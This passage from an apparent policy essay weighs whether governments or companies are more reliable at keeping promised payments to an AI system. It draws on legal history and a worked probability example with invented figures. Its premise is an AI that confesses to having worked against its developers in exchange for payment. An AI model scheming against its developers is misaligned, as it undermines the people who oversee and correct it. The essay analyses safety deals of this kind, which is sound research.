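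The best reason to involve a state is that it can bind new owners. If a developer failed, an American bankruptcy court could approve the sale of its assets free of many earlier claims, and the buyer might delete a model that the developer had promised to keep. A contract cannot reliably bind someone who never signed it. A statute could put the duty on whoever holds the weights, much as SB 53 applies to any developer that meets its definition, whoever owns it. The government would still have to enforce the statute, and Trump declined for months to enforce the law on the sale of TikTok. A buyer could also move the weights abroad.

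Both government guarantees and company promises depend on courts, which supports using the state to enforce promises more than using it as the party that pays. A company that has signed a binding contract must answer to the courts whoever is in office. Changes of government since 2023 have ended many policies but left ordinary contract law in place. Using the state as an enforcer also requires less of future politicians, who only have to leave the courts alone rather than keep supporting a payment to an AI.

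### Why it might not

One argument against relying on government guarantees is that an election can replace the government that made them. New governments kept the parts of their predecessors' AI policies that they found useful, such as the American testing agreements. Paying an AI for a confession it made years earlier would bring a new government no comparable benefit, unless that government wanted other AIs to trust it. Waiting for a friendlier party to take power might not help either, since votes of 93 to 2 in Tennessee and 94 to 2 in Oklahoma suggest that opposition to legal rights for AIs is bipartisan.

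A government can reduce the risk that a later administration will break its promise to an AI system by putting the promised money in an outside trust before the next election. The government would lose some control over the money, but the AI has little reason to value a promise that depends on that control.

Another disadvantage of government guarantees is that governments, unlike companies, have immunity from lawsuits. A government could consent to lawsuits in the guarantee itself, but a later legislature could withdraw that consent, as Congress did for the gold bonds.

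Governments can also change the law their promises depend on, as Congress did to the savings banks. They can do the same to company promises. Congress cancelled gold clauses in private contracts as well as government ones, so an AI that chose a company to avoid political risk would still face some of it.

An AI cannot sue to enforce a promise from either a government or a company, so this limitation is no reason to prefer companies. A human trustee could sue in either case. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted, someone can create a trust for a purpose instead of a person and name someone to enforce it, usually for no more than 21 years. Such a trust might cover a 20-year promise, though no court appears to have tested one for an AI.

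The right to sue is also not enough by itself, as Lone Wolf's defeat showed. A guarantee to one AI could resemble the promise that Pamela Coughlan persuaded a British court to uphold, since it would be clear, made to a single party and costly only in money. But it is much less certain that judges would consider it unfair to break a guarantee to an AI that had admitted working against its developers.

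On balance, these arguments favour a division of labour. A state is most useful for making rules that bind later owners and for running the courts, and least reliable as the only source of a payment that future politicians would have to approve.

### Broken policies and broken bargains

Defenders of state guarantees can fairly object that most of the commitments reversed since 2023 were policies that governments had not offered in exchange for anything. Biden's reporting duty was not part of a bargain with developers, and Labour did not owe anyone an AI bill in return for a concession. Dropping a policy disappoints a government's supporters, but a government might hesitate to withhold payment it had promised an AI system for a confession, because that would cheat the other party.

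The older court cases offer a partial test. The savings banks, the gold bondholders, the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache nations and the Swedish shipping company had all done what their bargains required. The governments still broke their promises to all four, and only the savings banks recovered money in court.

These cases cannot show how often governments break bargains, because people rarely sue over promises that a government keeps, such as the US Treasury's yearly interest payments to bondholders. The cases do show that giving a government something in return for a promise does not reliably stop it from breaking that promise. Doing so can help the injured party win compensation if there is a contract, an official with authority to sign it and a loss that a court can measure.

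In a more recent example, the Commerce Department promised confidentiality to the AI companies that answered its 2024 survey, and the promise survived the revocation of Biden's order. But the promise rested on a statute, which may be what protected it, rather than the fact that the companies had given something in return.

A bargain with an AI may also be less safe than a policy. A government that drops a testing programme loses the results of future tests, but one that refuses to pay an AI after it has confessed keeps everything it learned. The objection that the record of policy reversals is a poor measure of the risk is therefore valid, but the risk is not necessarily lower. It depends on whether someone who can go to court holds a contract, and on whether the money has already left the government's control.

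### A worked example

The form and length of a promise can affect its chance of being kept, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a government promises to pay an AI in 20 years, and the country changes government five times before then. If the promise is only a policy, with a 0.8 chance of surviving each change, it has a 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, chance of surviving all five. If a statute raises the chance at each change to 0.95, the overall chance is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. A company with a 0.96 chance of keeping the same promise each year has a 0.96²⁰, or about 0.44, chance of keeping it for all 20 years.

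The company's promise is more likely than the government's policy to last 20 years. The company has a 0.85 chance of keeping its promise through each four-year period, compared with 0.8 for the government, and this small difference compounds.

| Who has to perform | 20 years, five changes of government | 3 years, one change |
|---|---|---|
| Government, by policy | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Government, by statute | 0.77 | 0.95 |
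| Company | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Either the company or the government, by policy | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Both the company and the government, by policy | 0.14 | 0.71 |

Adding a government to a company's deal with an AI can make the deal much better or much worse for the AI. If either the company or the government can make the whole payment alone, the AI goes unpaid only when both fail, so the chance of payment over 20 years is 1 − (0.67 × 0.56), or about 0.62. If both have to act, for instance because the company holds the money and a minister must approve its release, the chance is 0.33 × 0.44, or about 0.145. An AI that would accept 10 if payment were certain, and that values each unit equally, would want an offer of about 16 in the first arrangement and 69 in the second.

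These two results assume that the company's failure and the government's are independent. They probably would not be, since a serious accident involving an AI could turn voters and company directors against payment at the same time. In the extreme case, where the company keeps its promise whenever the government does, the chance that at least one pays falls to 0.44 and the chance that both pay rises to 0.33.

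A government can also forbid a company to keep its promise. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's export controls made Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks, so the company would have had to break a promise to keep them available. If every government that drops its own guarantee also bans the company from paying, the chance of payment falls from 0.62 to 0.33, the same as if the company had promised nothing. If half of those governments impose a ban, the chance is about 0.48.

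The example also makes governments look more reliable than they are, because it assumes that they break promises only after a change of government. Officials told the US institute to stop publishing its findings when there had been no such change. If the government in office also had a 2.8 per cent chance each year of breaking the promise, the chance that the statutory promise is kept would fall from 0.77 to 0.44, the same as for the company's promise.

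A three-year promise would usually face at most one change of government. With one change, the policy has a 0.8 chance of surviving, the statute 0.95 and the company 0.96³, or 0.88. The chance of payment is 0.98 if either the company or the government acting by policy can pay, and 0.71 if payment requires both. With no change, the government's chance of surviving in the model is 1, which is too high for the same reason as before.

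Whether a government or a company makes the promise therefore matters less over three years, which supports the taxonomy's case for deals that people can complete soon. But a short deal also leaves less time to find out whether the AI kept its side. Redwood Research wanted to hold most of the money in escrow for that reason, and the longer the money stays there, the more the AI depends on governments and companies that do not yet exist.
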